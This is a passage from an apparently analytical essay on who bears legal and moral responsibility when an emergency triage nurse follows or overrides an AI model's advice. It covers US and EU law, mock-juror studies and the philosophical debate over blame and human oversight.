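To win against the nurse, the family must show that the nurse fell below the standard of care and that this caused the death. The standard is what a reasonably competent triage nurse would have done in the circumstances, and other nurses would usually testify about it as experts. A bad outcome does not prove negligence. Nurses in the Californian data missed about a third of critically ill patients, which suggests that even competent nurses sometimes miss them. However, a court can find a practice careless even if it is common.

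Much would depend on whether the nurse asked how the pain began before agreeing with the model, because sudden onset is a warning sign of a torn aorta. A nurse who asked and got a vague answer has a reasonable defence. The defence is weak if the nurse didn't ask because a level was already on the screen. The model's suggestion helps the nurse only if it was based on the relevant facts, so it is poor evidence that level 3 was reasonable if nobody entered the sudden onset.

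The family must also show that a more urgent level would have changed the outcome. In the Californian study of delays, undertriaged patients with a torn aorta had their scan ordered only 8.9 minutes later than others, so the hospital could argue that level 2 would not have saved him. Suppose prompt treatment would have given him a 40% chance of survival and the delay cut it to 25%. Under the traditional rule the family gets nothing, because he would probably have died even with prompt treatment. Some states instead compensate for the lost chance, which here is the drop from 40% to 25%. If the full damages were $2 million, the family would receive 15% of that, or $300,000.

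A state nursing board can take disciplinary action against a nurse's licence even if nobody sues. In California, the grounds include incompetence and gross negligence, and the state's regulations define gross negligence as an extreme departure from the standard of care. A single reasonable misjudgement about a patient who looked well is unlikely to meet that test.

The American Nurses Association's code of ethics holds nurses accountable for their own practice. It is not a statute, but boards and expert witnesses can refer to it. The University of Minnesota's *AI needs a nurse* describes a study in which a 12-member expert panel compared the 2025 code with current uses of AI. Patricia Ball Dunlap, a co-author of the study, said that nurses who cannot understand why an algorithm flagged a patient may find it harder to meet their duty to advocate for that patient. The same difficulty arises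 when a nurse can't tell why a triage model put a patient in level 3.

### The hospital's two kinds of liability

Employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, so if the nurse was negligent, the hospital normally pays. The family can also claim that the hospital was itself negligent, and that claim can succeed even if the nurse acted reasonably. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital that had treated a young man who lost a leg after complications under a plaster cast. The court held that the jury could consider the hospital's own rules and its accreditation standards as evidence of what it should have done.

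In the aorta case, the family's lawyers would ask how the hospital chose the model, whether it tested the model on its own patients, who set the thresholds and whether anyone reviewed the model's mistakes. An audit showing that the model often put patients with torn aortas in level 3 would hurt the hospital's defense if managers had neither adjusted the model nor warned nurses. A hospital that never checked would also be at risk, because a jury could decide that a reasonable hospital would have done so.

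Limits on overrides create a risk for the hospital. If the nurse had wanted to record level 2 but a one-level limit had forced the nurse to record level 3, the hospital would have to defend that limit.

The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act requires hospitals to screen everyone who comes to an emergency department and asks for care. Triage sets the order in which patients are seen and does not count as this screening. In *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the family of a woman who had waited about two hours without an examination and later died. The court held that such a delay can amount to a refusal to screen. Under this law, a wrong triage level matters less than how long the patient then waits to be examined.

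### The manufacturer and the question of a defect

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, in some cases without proving that the maker was careless. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. If a court decides that this model is a product, the family could argue that its design was defective or that the company failed to warn about its weaknesses.

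One wrong suggestion does not prove that the design is defective. KATE made mistakes in its original test, but fewer than the nurses did. Many states require the family to show that a safer design was feasible. The family might propose a lower threshold for level 2, and the company could answer that this would have sent more patients who were not in danger to the front of the queue. If the hospital set the threshold, the company could also argue that the hospital made the relevant design decision.

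A failure-to-warn claim could be more promising if the company knew that the model underrated patients whose pain had eased. Makers of drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the professional who prescribes the product. Courts would have to decide whether warning the hospital is enough when the nurse who uses the tool has never seen the warning.

An older software case shows that such claims can proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a surgeon used hospital software to order continuous monitoring of a patient's oxygen level, but the software scheduled it to start the next morning. The patient suffered brain damage. A lower court ruled for the software company, but a federal appeals court revived the claim. The dispute was about how an order-entry screen worked, not AI or triage, so the case does not settle how a court should judge a model that is usually right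 but wrong about one patient.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites Civil Code section 1714.46 for this rule. The hospital and the manufacturer could still dispute causation or blame each other.

### When the nurse overrides correct advice

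If the model suggests level 2 because of the man's age and history of high blood pressure, and the nurse enters level 3, the family's case against the nurse is easier to explain because a warning was on the screen. But the model's advice does not set the standard of care. Competent nurses have good reason to disagree with a tool that produces many false alarms, as the one in Copenhagen did.

The nurse's recorded reasons therefore matter. A note that the pain had gone and that both arms had the same blood pressure would show that the nurse had considered the danger. If there were no note, the family could argue that the nurse dismissed the warning without reading it. Jurors may also judge a nurse who departed from correct advice more harshly than the legal standard requires, and researchers have tested this possibility with mock jurors.

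The hospital would still be liable for a negligent override. It might also be at fault if managers knew that frequent false alarms had led staff to ignore the tool. The manufacturer has its strongest defence in this case because the advice was right. The family would have to show that a defect, such as a display that hid the reason for the warning, made the nurse reject the advice.

### When the nurse follows wrong advice against visible signs

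In a third version, the man is grey and sweating and says the pain feels like tearing. The model suggests level 3 because the nurse has entered only "back pain" and normal vital signs, and the nurse accepts it. The nurse's position is weakest in this version, because the danger was apparent without the model and the ESI already required the nurse to ask whether the situation was high-risk. A nursing board could also treat this case more seriously, because California's definition of gross negligence covers a single failure to take ordinary precautions when the nurse knew, or should have known, that the patient's life could be at risk.

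The manufacturer would probably argue that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause, a later event so significant that it ends the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. Courts are less likely to accept this argument when the later mistake was foreseeable. Researchers have written about automation bias since the 1990s, so the family could argue that a company selling triage advice should have expected some nurses to accept it too readily.

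The hospital and the manufacturer have different interests in blaming the nurse. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the nurse, 20% to the hospital's own failings and 30% to the manufacturer, in a state where each party pays only its own share. The hospital would pay 70%, because it also pays for its employee's negligence. Shifting fault from the manufacturer to the nurse would save the manufacturer money at the hospital's expense. The purchase contract may change who finally pays, since hospitals and software companies can agree to cover each other's losses.

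### How the log becomes evidence

A triage tool can record what the nurse entered, what advice appeared, how long it stayed on the screen and what the nurse did next. Lawyers for the family can normally demand such records before trial. In the first version of the case, the log might show that the nurse accepted level 3 two seconds after it appeared. The nurse may have already chosen level 3 during the conversation and needed only one click to confirm it, but accepting the advice so quickly looks careless. If the system stored the nurse's own level before showing the advice, the log could show whether the nurse had already chosen level 3.

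Log data can also protect nurses, for example by showing that a nurse entered "sudden onset" and the model did not use it, or that the software blocked the level the nurse wanted. To reconstruct the advice, the hospital also needs to keep the model version and threshold in use that day, because the latest version might produce a different level from the same entries.

Lawsuits tend to come from the worst cases. Suppose nurses override 1,000 suggestions of level 2 and are right 970 times. The lawsuits will come from the other 30, and in each of them the log will record a correct suggestion that the nurse overrode. An expert who sees only those records could easily overestimate how reliable the advice looked to a nurse at the time. The results of all 1,000 overrides would give a fairer picture, but a court might not admit them as evidence.

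Aggregate records can also help the family by showing what managers knew. Federal law protects some analyses that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations, but it does not make the patient's original record confidential in a lawsuit. The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would define "override data" to include audit data and other records of whether individual professionals followed the software.

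### When decision software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but federal law excludes some decision software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information and support the decision of a professional, such as a registered nurse. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

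A triage model that uses typed notes and one set of vital signs could meet the first two conditions, because the FDA does not generally treat routine vital signs taken at a single visit as a signal pattern. The third condition is harder to meet. The FDA interprets it as covering software that offers options, and a suggested level 3 is a single answer. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. But competent nurses might choose either level for a patient on the border between 2 and 3.

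The fourth condition is the main obstacle. The FDA does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. The agency's reasoning also rests partly on automation bias, which it notes increases when people must act urgently. In January 2026 the FDA moved this test from the third condition to the fourth, but Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still did not define "time critical".

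None of the agency's examples concerns emergency acuity levels, but one about back pain resembles the case of the man with the torn aorta. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain can avoid enforcement of the device rules, but the same kind of software for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency cannot. Software that determines whether a suspected stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre is also a device, and so is software that raises an alarm for sepsis.

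Manufacturers have some grounds to argue that such a tool is not a device. At the town hall transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the agency said that an acute care setting does not by itself make software a device. He added that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth condition, because that depends on whether the professional has time to consider the basis for the software's advice. A triage nurse has a few minutes and has personally entered most of the information, but a tool that sorts every arrival must also handle the patients for whom those minutes matter most. The examples therefore suggest that such a tool is probably a device, although the guidance is not binding and the FDA could decide differently about a particular product.

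The classification affects what happens after the man dies. If the model is a device, the hospital must report a death that the device may have caused or contributed to, and the manufacturer has its own reporting duties. The company would usually have needed FDA clearance before selling it. If the model is not a device, these requirements don't apply, but the family can still sue. Approval through the FDA's most demanding route blocks many state-law claims against a manufacturer, while the simpler clearance that most devices receive usually does not.

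Under the fourth condition, a company that wants to avoid device regulation has to design its tool so that nurses can check the advice. If a nurse then accepts wrong advice, the company can argue that the nurse had the information needed to reject it. The Ohio State experiment suggests that it may be unrealistic to expect nurses to catch such errors, because participants followed misleading predictions even when annotations marked the relevant data.

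### The federal rule on discriminatory tools

Hospitals that receive federal health funding also must not discriminate through decision tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, under section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

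TriageGO uses age and sex, so a hospital that adopts it has to consider both. The rule does not forbid these inputs, and age is medically relevant to many conditions. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the duty is ongoing, but the government has not specified how often hospitals must assess a tool. The definition also covers non-automated tools, such as a paper triage scale.

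Checking a tool's inputs will not find every problem. KATE's developers left ethnicity out, so the required check for risky inputs would not flag KATE on that ground. The general ban on discrimination still applies if using KATE leads to it, for example because nurses accept its warnings more often for White patients than for Black patients.

### State laws on a nurse's right to override

In 2026 California considered two bills on nurses' independence from decision software, and the governor signed only one, AB 1979, which became law on 30 September. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association as its sponsor. The law requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) covers advice about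 the "timing of care", a phrase that fits triage well. Like most California laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law also bars hospitals from using AI to perform, on its own, any clinical function that legally requires a licence. It does not expressly allow nurses to override the model in every case, or ban retaliation against a nurse who does so. A rule limiting nurses to one triage level above or below the model's suggestion would be hard to reconcile with independent judgment, but a court might have to decide whether the hospital had still taken reasonable steps.

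AB 2575 would have gone further, banning retaliation against workers for using their professional judgment and letting them bring a claim if it happened. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, it also addressed the argument that a worker's failure to override the software was a superseding cause. National Nurses United wanted to stop companies from using that argument to scapegoat nurses. In the third version of the case, the bill would have removed the manufacturer's most obvious defence.

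Opponents objected that the bill would protect careless workers. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* describes it as barring action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". But the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reports that an amendment limited the ban to retaliation based solely on a worker overriding or relying on the tool, and preserved the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. Under the amended bill, a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who ignored a grey, sweating patient. The governor vetoed the bill the same day he signed AB 1979.

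Other states have passed laws on different questions. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, of which 29 became law. Washington reserved nursing titles for licensed humans (Nodell, *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse*, 2026). That law bars anyone from presenting an automated triage tool as a nurse, but it does not settle who is accountable for the tool's advice.

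*HB4804*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would prohibit triage decisions that rely solely on AI and give nurses access to the main factors behind a recommendation. It is unclear whether the first rule would cover the man in the waiting room. A nurse approved his level, but if the nurse did so in two seconds without a separate assessment, the decision may in practice have relied solely on the model.

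### Triage under the EU's AI Act

In the EU, the AI Act explicitly lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, along with systems that set priorities for dispatching ambulances. Unlike the American rules, this listing does not depend on whether a nurse has time to review the advice. A triage system may also be a medical device under separate EU rules.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Informing nurses about automation bias would address only part of this duty, and the experiments with deliberately wrong advice suggest that a general warning often fails to prevent the bias.

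Article 26 sets duties for hospitals, as deployers of the system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Hospitals must tell staff before introducing the system and tell patients when it helps to make decisions about them. The Shanghai nurse who asked whether the nurse or the AI should take the lead would be entitled to a clearer answer from a European hospital, because a nurse without authority to override the system could not provide the required oversight.

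These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026). The Act's list names triage tools, which may also be medical devices, so it is safer for a hospital to prepare for the earlier date.

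If the man had died in a European hospital this month, his family could not rely on a breach of these duties. National negligence law and existing rules on medical devices and personal data would still apply. Even after 2027, the family could not claim compensation under the Act itself, but a breach could be evidence that the hospital or the provider had been careless.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

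A different law covers compensation for defective products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. The date the company released the model could therefore matter as much to the family as the date of the death, and a major update after 9 December 2026 may count as a new product.

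The family would have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a single wrong suggestion would not be enough to prove a defect. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

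The directive makes it easier to prove what happened inside a complex system. Once the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as tests on patients with torn aortas. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. A third presumption applies when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's design duties apply, a triage tool that does not let nurses override it could fall under this presumption.

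Blaming the nurse would help the manufacturer less than it might in the United States. Under the directive, if a defect contributed to the harm, another person's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the patient. In the third version of the case, the manufacturer of a defective tool could owe the family full compensation even though the nurse ignored visible signs. It might then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. If the tool was not defective, the family would have only its negligence claims against the nurse and the hospital.

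Families usually have three years to bring a claim under the directive, from the date they knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. A hospital that deletes its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could therefore destroy the best record of what the nurse saw long before anyone files a claim.

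## Who is blamed, and who should be

Courts have decided too few negligence cases about medical AI to show how they will treat a clinician who rejected a model's advice. Researchers have instead asked potential jurors to judge invented cases. Participants mostly judged clinicians more harshly for rejecting correct advice than for following wrong advice. The clinicians in the best experiments were all physicians, so the results may not apply to triage nurses.

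### Lay judgments of a physician's choice of dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which each participant read one of four versions of a story about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version, so the physician had either followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

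In March 2020, 2,060 American adults completed the survey. The researchers analysed responses from 1,356 of them and excluded the rest, nearly all for failing questions about the story. The exclusions left 401 people in one version and only 284 in another, but the results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases and do not use juries. The table shows the average ratings, where higher means less blame. The paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

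| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the larger dose, as advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose, against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the larger dose, against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose helps isolate the effect of the advice. For either dose, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in the 2023 American sample. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication. The pattern did recur, but the effect was about a third as large in the American sample and smaller still among German adults.

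The ratings also suggest some leniency. Only one of the 16 averages is below the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think a reasonable physician could have made the decision, even when it went against the advice and the patient was harmed. The German physicians were the most lenient. If nurses are as lenient with other nurses, a nursing board might be easier on a nurse than a jury would, but nobody has tested this.

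### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

In the other main experiment, participants gave something closer to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the research, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people considered two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether an AI system was involved, what it had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

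In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. With roughly 260 people per version, chance could explain the decrease of about six percentage points but not the increase of about 18.

Telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong helped the radiologist. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third. Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to assume AI is always right until told otherwise. Participants may also have reasoned that if the AI rarely missed a bleed, one it did miss must have been hard to see. Either way, a hospital that measures its triage tool's error rates would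 give a nurse's lawyers useful evidence to show a jury.

### What these results mean for nurses

No published experiment appears to have tested how mock jurors judge a nurse who followed or overrode a triage model. Experiments involving nurses have covered other questions, such as whether a human or robot nurse should obey a doctor's order to medicate an unwilling patient.

The experiment closest to triage is *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), though it does not include a nurse. Participants read about a hospital that used an AI system to assess emergency patients. They blamed the hospital more if the patient died, and the outcome affected their blame of the hospital more than their blame of the system. This result is a reason for caution about all judgments made after a disaster, since a nurse may make the same decision about 100 similar patients and be blamed only for the one who died.

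Several differences make it hard to predict how jurors would treat a nurse. The physicians in these cases chose a treatment or read a scan, but a triage level mainly affects how long a patient waits. People often dispute whether the wait caused the harm, though Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to treat causation as settled. A radiologist can also re-examine a scan, while a nurse cannot later show jurors how the patient looked at the desk. Jurors might expect a nurse to defer to the hospital's software more than a physician would, and so punish an override more severely. Or they might see the nurse as an employee following the hospital's process, and blame the hospital.

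### What a nurse who feared blame would do

The earlier example of managers who blame wrong overrides more heavily used invented numbers. The brain-bleed case supplies measured ones, if jurors would treat nurses like radiologists. Let R be the blame for rejecting advice that proves right and F the blame for following advice that proves wrong. A nurse who wants only to avoid blame, and who puts the probability that the advice is wrong at p, should override it when

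p × F > (1 − p) × R, which means p > R / (R + F)

With R at about 0.74 and F at 0.50, the threshold is 60%, so a nurse who was 55% sure the advice was wrong would still follow it.

The usual argument that liability pushes clinicians to comply doesn't fit triage well. In the brain-bleed case, both errors left a patient with an untreated bleed. In triage, one error makes a sick patient wait and the other sends someone to the front of the queue unnecessarily. People rarely sue because another patient was seen first. When the nurse and the model disagree, choosing the more urgent level is therefore legally safe, even if it is wrong. That means accepting the advice if the model suggests level 2 and the nurse prefers level 3, and overriding it if the levels are reversed.

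A nurse who feared only lawsuits would therefore choose the more urgent of the two levels, whether it was the nurse's own or the model's. The experiment suggests that showing the advice would strengthen this tendency, because a correct warning on the record makes a missed diagnosis look much worse, while a reassuring suggestion offers the nurse little protection. The main danger from juries would then be overtriage rather than obedience to the model.

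Nurses' decisions in practice only partly support this prediction. Most of the nurses' overrides at the large Canadian hospital were towards greater urgency. But nurses at Yale assigned more patients to the less urgent levels 4 and 5 after they began using TriageGO, which does not fit defensive triage, although the mix of patients had also changed.

People also ignore advice more often than they would if they strongly feared blame. Swedish dispatch staff overrode the model in about a fifth of situations. Physicians in Maastricht almost never acted on a risk score, but the score did not recommend an action, so a lawyer would struggle to show that they had rejected advice.

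The largest study of real overrides concerns physicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the scans that the AI flagged as showing a clot, but by the second year they rejected 12%. From the first day, a radiologist could be sued for dismissing a correct flag, so fear of liability cannot easily explain why rejections were common at first and then fell. The radiologists may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it so closely.

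In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists and other doctors worried about the legal risk if their assessment differed from the AI's. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" But lawsuits are rare and come years later. A manager's reaction, such as the discipline that the nurse at UC Davis feared, is more immediate and probably influences a triage nurse more. A full waiting room, which pushes nurses towards less urgent levels, probably does too.

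### The moral crumple zone

Predicting who will get the blame does not settle who deserves it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the wrong person. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology. The argument can be set out in three premises:

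1. People deserve blame for an outcome only as far as they could control it.
2. In an automated system, the operator shares control with designers, managers and regulators.
3. After an accident, attention settles on the operator.

It follows that the operator tends to receive more blame than is fair, and the others less.

Elish's evidence for the third premise comes from famous accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which was full, and shut off the pumps that would have helped. Managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the trouble. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. When an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, American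 news reports focused on the pilots' confusion after the speed sensors froze. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that aircraft.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and plaintiffs and journalists blamed the machine. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and that investigators had spent months on the problem before the public heard about it. A triage nurse is more exposed to blame. The nurse has seen the patient, approved the triage level and left a record of both, so it is easy to believe that the nurse was in control.

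*The Clinician's Veto* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that prescribe drugs, supports this concern. Participants generally held organisations more responsible than individuals. The exception was when the AI referred a prescription to a clinician who reviewed it and agreed. Participants then placed more responsibility on the clinician. A triage nurse reviews every suggestion, and so is in the same position as that clinician.

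Elish's argument applies best when a hospital's threshold, a missing warning or a limit on overrides did much to cause the error, but the investigation looks no further than the nurse who accepted the advice. It does not excuse every operator. A nurse who accepts level 3 for a man who is grey and sweating has the information and the authority to override it.

### The responsibility gap

Elish thinks that blame lands on the wrong person. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with some machines there may be no right person. The argument is as follows:

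1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had other options.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot predict what it will do.
3. They therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.

If so, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

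One of Matthias's examples is a neural network that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells in places with no experienced pathologist. He rejects the idea of having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the network is meant for places without one. With a triage model, a nurse who can assess the patient is at the screen. The nurse's presence removes the feature that made the responsibility gap seem unavoidable, though it does not prove that the nurse should carry all the responsibility.

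The second premise is also weaker for triage. Matthias is mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. If a company trains and tests a triage model, then leaves it unchanged until the next update, it cannot predict the model's answer for every patient, but it can measure how often the model underrates patients with a torn aorta. Knowing that risk makes the company responsible for how it responds. Matthias accepts something similar in a footnote, where he says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers.

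*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues more generally that a responsibility gap would appear only if the AI were enough of an agent to be morally responsible for what it did. If it is just a complex piece of technology, the familiar rules apply. The designer is responsible for how it performs, the institution and the physician share responsibility for using it, and the physician is responsible for acting on its output.

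That closes the gap in theory but leaves the clinician with the last and most visible share of responsibility. *Diffused responsibility* describes a harder case, in which a clinician disagrees with a system but follows its recommendation because it has always been right before. This time the recommendation is wrong and the patient is harmed. The clinician is partly responsible for choosing to follow it. But relying on a good record is not foolish, and the people who supplied the evidence of that record and those who decided how much disagreement to tolerate contributed to the choice.

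### Green's critique of human oversight

Hospitals often answer concerns about a tool by pointing out that a nurse makes the final decision. Green (2021), writing about algorithms in government, argues that this kind of assurance can make matters worse. Officials accept flawed tools because they expect a person to catch the mistakes, but people cannot do this reliably. The promise of oversight therefore makes a tool look safer than it is, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person assigned to oversee it.

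The experiments with deliberately wrong advice support the claim that people miss many errors, but they do not show that oversight is worthless. Participants in the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues rejected half of the wrong recommendations, though they also rejected some correct ones. Some of the nurses at Yale did better than the tool would have done alone.

Green's argument is strongest against a hospital that relies on nurses' power to override the tool instead of testing it. A hospital that had measured how many of the tool's errors its nurses catch could make an honest claim about oversight. Few hospitals, if any, have published that figure for triage.

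### Protocols, instruments and shared responsibility

Nurses have always worked with rules that other people wrote, and they have remained responsible for their decisions. A model's suggestion is only partly like those rules, because a nurse shown "level 3" may not be able to tell which facts the model used. With the ESI, the nurse can see each of the four questions and notice where a patient does not fit.

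A blood-pressure monitor is a better comparison for a triage model. Nurses cannot inspect the monitor's circuits, and nobody expects them to. They are responsible for fitting the cuff properly and for repeating a reading that does not match how the patient looks. The hospital is responsible for buying a sound monitor and maintaining it. Under the same division, nurses using a triage model would be responsible for entering the facts and looking at the patient, while the hospital and manufacturer would be responsible for the reliability of its suggestions.

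People can also share responsibility for a harm without each being less responsible. A court dividing damages has to make the shares add up to 100%, but moral blame has no fixed total. If a manager ignores an audit showing that a tool underrates how urgently small children need care, and a nurse ignores a child who is visibly struggling to breathe, the manager's fault does not reduce the nurse's.

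### Whether responsibility keeps people alert

Some people fear that clinicians will stop checking advice if they are no longer accountable for the result. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested how physicians respond to different statements about responsibility. They analysed results from 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups, who diagnosed 10 written cases. After giving a diagnosis, the physicians saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change their diagnosis.

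A control group received no statement about responsibility and was right 59.2% of the time. Physicians who were told they had full responsibility did about the same, at 59.6%. Those who were told they shared it equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6% of the time, though this drop could be due to chance. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely. The last group saw reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and they were right 71.7% of the time.

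The group with shared responsibility and the group with reminders changed their diagnoses about equally often, and both did so more often than the control group. The reminders therefore seem to have improved the physicians' choice of which advice to accept, rather than the amount they accepted. The Swedish dispatch staff seemed to lack this selectiveness.

The result gives some support to the fear that sharing responsibility reduces vigilance, since equal sharing did not help and may have done harm. It does not support the idea that heavier responsibility makes people more careful. The reminders may have worked simply because they made physicians stop and look again, and a prompt that didn't mention responsibility might do the same. The physicians faced no real patients or lawsuits, each group was small, and a nurse who saw such a prompt 30 times a shift might learn to click past it.

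### Knowledge, control and a real alternative in a few minutes

Matthias's conditions are widely accepted and can be applied to a nurse who has three to five minutes with each patient.

A nurse can know what the patient said, how the patient looks, and that the tool sometimes makes mistakes. The nurse cannot know that the tool tends to underrate a particular condition unless someone has found this out and passed it on. Ignorance is therefore a good excuse for not suspecting a hidden flaw, but a poor one for not noticing that the patient was sweating, because noticing such things is the purpose of triage. Lack of time can excuse missing a subtle clue, but not accepting suggestions all night without checking them. If the hospital allowed so little time that nobody could have checked, it bears much of the responsibility for that habit.

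The nurse usually controls the recorded triage level, but not the threshold behind the model's suggestion, the number of staff or the length of the wait. If no bed is available, a correct level 2 does not help the patient, and the nurse should not be held accountable for that.

An override button alone does not give a nurse a real alternative to the model's advice. If overrides are limited to one level, the nurse's preferred level may not appear on the screen, though the nurse can still call a physician. If nurses are disciplined for overriding whenever the patient turns out to be well, few would often take that risk. The risk reduces a nurse's blame for not overriding but doesn't remove it, since a nurse who is sure that a patient is dying should still speak up.

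There will still be cases where the patient looked well, the tool had no known flaw, the nurse asked the right questions, and the patient died anyway. Nobody is to blame for these deaths, which also happen when nurses work without a model.

### Paying the patient: no-fault schemes and hospital-first liability

A no-fault scheme would pay injured patients from a common fund, regardless of who was careless. New Zealand has long compensated many medical injuries this way. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. One respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, wrote that blame mattered less than "insight and then change, as well as compensation where applicable".

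Such a scheme would suit cases in which nobody did anything wrong. It would also let a nurse describe a mistake openly without giving the other side evidence. But the family would still have to show that the triage level caused the harm, which is often the hardest part. And unless hospitals with poor records paid more into the fund, they would have less financial reason to fix a bad tool.

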